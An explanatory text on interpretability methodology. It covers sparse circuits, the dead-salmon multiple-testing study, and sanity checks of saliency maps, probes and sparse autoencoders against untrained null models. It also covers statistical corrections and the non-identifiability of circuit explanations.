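Researchers can instead train networks that are easier to trace. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), OpenAI's Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained small language models in which nearly every weight is zero. On simple tasks, the circuits they found were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar ability. One circuit determines whether quoted text in computer code should end with a single or a double quotation mark. One neuron detects that a quotation has opened, another registers which mark opened it, and an attention layer copies that information to the end. To check the circuits, the team held everything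 outside them at its average activity over ordinary training text. A person can follow the procedure these circuits carry out, but such sparse models take far more computing power to train than ordinary ones of the same ability.

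## Checking for false findings with untrained networks

A method that finds a convincing circuit or description in a trained network might find an equally convincing one in a network that has learned nothing. Testing the result on the network it came from cannot rule this out. Researchers therefore run the method on a null model, a comparison system that lacks the property they are looking for, such as the dead fish used in the best-known example from neuroscience.

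### A salmon in a brain scanner

In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what emotion each person must have been feeling. The scanner divides the tissue into small blocks called voxels and tracks a signal related to blood oxygen in each one. For every voxel, the team tested whether the signal was higher during the photographs than during rest. A voxel passed if chance alone would produce such a difference less than 0.1% of the time. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 passed, and several formed a cluster in the salmon's brain cavity.

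The team deliberately made the mistake of ignoring the number of tests. If no real effect exists anywhere, each test still has a 0.1% chance of passing, so 10,000 independent tests will produce 10,000 × 0.001 = 10 false positives on average. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.999^10,000, or more than 99.99%. For the salmon's 8,064 voxels, the expected number is about eight.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 10,000 tests, a result must reach 0.05 / 10,000 = 0.000005, which keeps the chance of even one false positive to 5% or less. A more lenient approach limits the expected share of false positives among the accepted results. The Benjamini-Hochberg method sorts the *m* p-values (the probabilities of results at least as extreme arising by chance) from smallest to largest, finds the largest *k* for which

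p_k ≤ (k / m) × q

and accepts the first *k* results. Here q is the share of false positives the researcher will tolerate. Bennett and colleagues tried a correction of each type, and no voxels passed, even when they raised the limit from 5% to 25%.

Many researchers had used a different safeguard, ignoring significant voxels unless several were adjacent. The salmon analysis also did this, requiring at least three. This rule offers limited protection because neighbouring voxels share noise and standard processing blurs the image, so false positives also tend to cluster. In the journal version of the study, Bennett and colleagues reported that 347 of 490 brain-scan studies (71%) in five journals from 2008 had corrected for multiple tests. At one conference session, only 9 of 42 presenters had. The salmon study won an Ig Nobel Prize, and a Scientific American blog post, *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience*,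 credits it with changing how researchers think about these corrections.

### Pictures that hardly depend on the network

The first well-known test of this kind on artificial networks examined saliency maps, which shade each pixel of a picture by its apparent importance to an image classifier's answer. In the simplest version, the shade is the gradient, which measures how much a score, such as the one for "bird", would change if that pixel changed slightly. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained classifiers with random ones, layer by layer from the output back, and checked whether the maps changed. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised the wrong labels but did no better than chance on new images.

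A map that explains what a network has learned should change greatly in both tests. Gradient maps and maps from a method called GradCAM did. Maps from another method, guided backpropagation, stayed almost the same however many layers the team randomised. In maps from several other methods, the outline of the bird remained visible, but whether a pixel counted for or against the answer was soon unrelated to the original map.

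The outline remains because some of these methods multiply the gradient by the picture's pixel values. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, the background pixels are zero, so the product is zero there whatever the network does, and the digit stands out even if the gradient is random. Adebayo and colleagues also got very similar pictures from an edge detector, an image-processing tool that uses no trained network. A person could easily conclude from such a map that the classifier had found the bird.

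### Probes on an untrained language model

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper by Maxime Méloux and colleagues, collects similar results for most of the field's main methods and describes new experiments with probes. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read some property from a network's activity, such as whether a film review is favourable.

The team gave the language model BERT random weights, ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it, and looked for components of its activity that correlated with the reviews' sentiment. Some correlations were significant at the 5% level. This is the same error that the salmon study illustrated, and the team expects a correction for multiple tests to remove these correlations. But a probe could also tell favourable from unfavourable reviews with some success, and a larger experiment showed that this result was harder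 to dismiss.

In that experiment, the team used 1,000 sentences to compare the trained BERT with 100 copies that had new random weights. Probes on every layer of the trained model did far better than guessing. None did significantly better than probes on the untrained copies, although those on the later layers seemed to be starting to do better. When the probes had to identify parts of speech, only those on the middle layers of the trained model beat those on the untrained copies.

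A probe can succeed on an untrained network because the network turns each word into an arbitrary but consistent pattern. If "awful" always produces much the same pattern, the probe can learn that this pattern goes with bad reviews. In that case, only the probe has learned about sentiment. The trained BERT may still represent sentiment, but this probe could not distinguish that representation from the presence of particular words.

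The team's third experiment separated the effect of training a model's embeddings from the effect of training its later layers. Embeddings are the lists of numbers that represent each token before the first layer. The experiment used probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160M's representations of their names. The null model kept the trained embeddings and randomised the layers after them. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. This fell to about 38% after the random layers. The trained layers did somewhat better than the random ones, and clearly better by the end of the model. The model had therefore learned some geography, but much of it was already in the embeddings.

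### Autoencoders on randomised models

Sparse autoencoders, which re-express a model's activity as many rarely active features, have had the most thorough test. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They made three untrained versions of each model. One had random weights with the same average and spread as the trained weights, another also kept the trained embeddings, and the third used the model's weights from before training. They trained new autoencoders on every version.

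For each autoencoder, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters wrote descriptions of 100 randomly chosen features and used them to predict which tokens activated each feature. In the largest model studied, the scores for these predictions overlapped between the trained and untrained versions. The gap was wider in the smallest models, which fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that such scores distinguished a trained one-layer model from a random one.

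Heap and colleagues also took a trained model and replaced each token's embedding with fresh random noise every time the token appeared. The scores fell almost to chance, so the scoring method does not give everything a high score. High scores require a token to have the same embedding each time it appears, as it does in a randomised model.

The features themselves did differ between trained and untrained models. The team measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens, using entropy:

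H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

where p_i is the share of the feature's activity that falls on token i. A feature that fires only on "papers" has an entropy of 0, while one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer. In the randomised models it stayed lower, and many features responded to a single word, such as "tasks" or "small". Such a feature is easy to describe correctly, so it gets a high score. Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score does not show that an autoencoder has found anything the model learned, and not that autoencoders find nothing more in trained models.

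Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, restricted the autoencoder and left the language model unchanged. In one version, each feature's direction had to stay close to a random starting point. These features scored 0.88 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for a normal autoencoder. The limit was loose, so this result is less damaging to autoencoders than it sounds. Each direction needed a cosine similarity of only 0.8 with its starting point, which still allows a similarity of 0.6 with any chosen direction at right angles to that starting point (0.8² + 0.6² = 1). When the team completely fixed what each feature responded to, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7. The stronger evidence comes from two tests on artificial data with known features. In the more realistic test, three of four autoencoder designs reproduced about 71% of the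 variation in the data but found only 7 to 9% of the features.

### Real structure without training

A positive result on an untrained network is not always a mistake. Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks may preserve structure in their input, which an autoencoder then correctly finds. Suppose the input is a sum of a few features, each with its own direction d_i and strength a_i. Multiplying it by a table of random weights W gives

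W(Σ a_i d_i) = Σ a_i (W d_i)

The same features are present at the same strengths, and only their directions have changed. Real networks also contain non-linear steps, but in the team's small simulations the structure persisted through them and sometimes became more pronounced.

A network's design can also contribute to a finding. Adebayo and colleagues mention image networks that can remove noise from a picture or fill in missing parts after being fitted to that picture alone. Lappalainen and colleagues' fly model is a biological example. Even without training, its wiring was enough to predict which cells respond to brightening and which to darkening.

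The dead salmon's active voxels reflected random noise, so a second scan would probably have produced a different set. A probe on an untrained BERT, however, should work about as well on new sentences as on the old ones. Repeating an experiment can therefore expose a chance finding, but it cannot show whether a repeatable finding is due to training. A layer's activity can differ between good and bad reviews even in an untrained network, so the claim that training taught the layer to recognise good reviews should be tested by comparison with an untrained network.

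### Running the comparison

The first step is to choose a null model that matches the claim. A researcher who thinks one layer of a language model has learned to represent sentiment can choose from several null models.

| Null model | What beating it suggests |
|---|---|
| Same network, shuffled sentiment labels | The layer's activity is related to sentiment |
| Same design, all weights random | Training contributed to the relation |
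| Trained embeddings, other weights random | Training of the later layers contributed |
| Same design, trained on a different task | Training on this task contributed |

Shuffling is often too weak a test. *PhysSAE* (2026) searched networks that solve equations from physics for quantities that vary smoothly over space and time. Shuffling a quantity's values destroys its smoothness, so every quantity passed the test easily. The study therefore used untrained networks and networks trained on other equations as controls. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), which compares language models with recordings of brain activity, uses models with random weights to measure what training adds beyond the model's design and the fitted readout. *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (2026) found that the choice of null model was one of its most consequential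 decisions. Its strictest test required a result to exceed the 95th percentile of every type of null model.

Next, the researcher repeats the entire analysis on each null model. This includes fitting a new probe or autoencoder, since one fitted to the trained network would put the null model at a disadvantage. If B null models produce scores to compare with the trained network's score, the p-value is

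p = (1 + number of null scores at least as high) / (B + 1)

For example, if 3 of 100 untrained networks match the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. The researcher should also report the size of the difference, because a tiny effect of training can be statistically significant.

The p-value then needs correcting for the number of tests. A researcher who tests 12 layers and uses the Bonferroni correction needs a p-value of at most 0.05 / 12, or about 0.004. With 100 null models, the lowest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01, so no layer could pass. At least 239 null models would be necessary.

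The last step is to confirm the finding on new data. If 10,000 tests produce ten false positives at the 0.1% level, testing those ten again on independent data at the same level would leave 0.01 false positives on average. Researchers must not use the new data to choose what to test. Bennett and colleagues warn that researchers who select voxels for their high correlation with a task and then report that correlation from the same data will get an inflated result.

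A null model can also be unfair in ways that are hard to notice. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) examined how often two reasonable ways of analysing the same language model led to different claims about its circuits. Overall, the circuits from these analyses seemed less consistent than random ones, but this was because random circuits with more than 1,000 connections touched all 156 components of the model and so always led to the same claim. Among circuits of equal size, those from the analyses were more consistent. Their claims about which layers mattered most differed in 27% of pairs, compared with 38% for random circuits. The methods therefore did better than chance, but a second team could easily have located the circuit in different layers.

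### Two circuits for one behaviour

Such disagreements can remain even if every analysis is correct. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and assumptions allow only one value for it. Similarly, an explanation of a network is identifiable if no other explanation meets the researcher's criteria.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes to treat every explanation as a statistical estimate. The researcher states which questions the explanation should answer, what kinds of explanation are allowed and how to measure errors. The quality of an explanation *e* is then its average error:

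L(e) = average over questions q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

Here D measures how far apart the two answers are. If several explanations share the lowest error, the researcher should report all of them. The paper also recommends a measure of uncertainty and a comparison with null models.

The paper's example is a network with one input, X, which is 0 or 1. Two units, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. To test a circuit, the researcher keeps its units and sets the others to zero.

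| | Output when X = 0 | Output when X = 1 | X = 0, A forced to 1 | X = 0, B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with A only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with B only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three circuits reproduce the normal behaviour perfectly, so no amount of ordinary data can distinguish them. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help, because A and B are equally small. Forcing one unit at a time to 1 identifies the correct circuit, because only the circuit with both units then gives the right answer every time. (In the last two columns, changing a unit outside a circuit doesn't affect that circuit's output.) In a large network, researchers may not know which interventions would distinguish the candidates.

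Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the possible explanations of networks small enough to search exhaustively in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. One network had two hidden layers of three units and had learned to output 1 if exactly one of its two inputs was 1. The team found 85 circuits in it that did this perfectly on their own. Each circuit's units could be interpreted as logic gates in about 536 ways on average, all consistent with their activity. The team also took two candidate procedures and used interventions to test where in the network each one matched. They found 159 perfect matches, including at least one for each procedure.

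These numbers probably overstate the disagreement, because many of the 85 circuits may differ only by a connection or two. But the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, perhaps because it left fewer spare units for each task. Large language models, which also learn many tasks, might therefore be easier to explain than these results suggest, though nobody can count their circuit interpretations in the same way.

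More flexible methods make the problem worse. To test whether a network follows a certain procedure, researchers need a way to translate between its activity and the procedure's variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the translation can be arbitrarily complex, then under reasonable assumptions any network can be matched to any algorithm. A powerful enough translation can perform the procedure's calculations itself. For instance, if a random network's activity still contains the numbers 27 and 15, the translation could calculate the 1 carried when adding them, even though the network never computed it. Most researchers allow only linear translations, which avoids this result but assumes that networks store information linearly.

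Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers will not mind having several explanations, provided each is useful for prediction or control. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but make identical predictions. The circuits in the table do not make identical predictions. Someone who believed that A alone produced the behaviour might disable A to stop it, but the network would still produce the behaviour through B.
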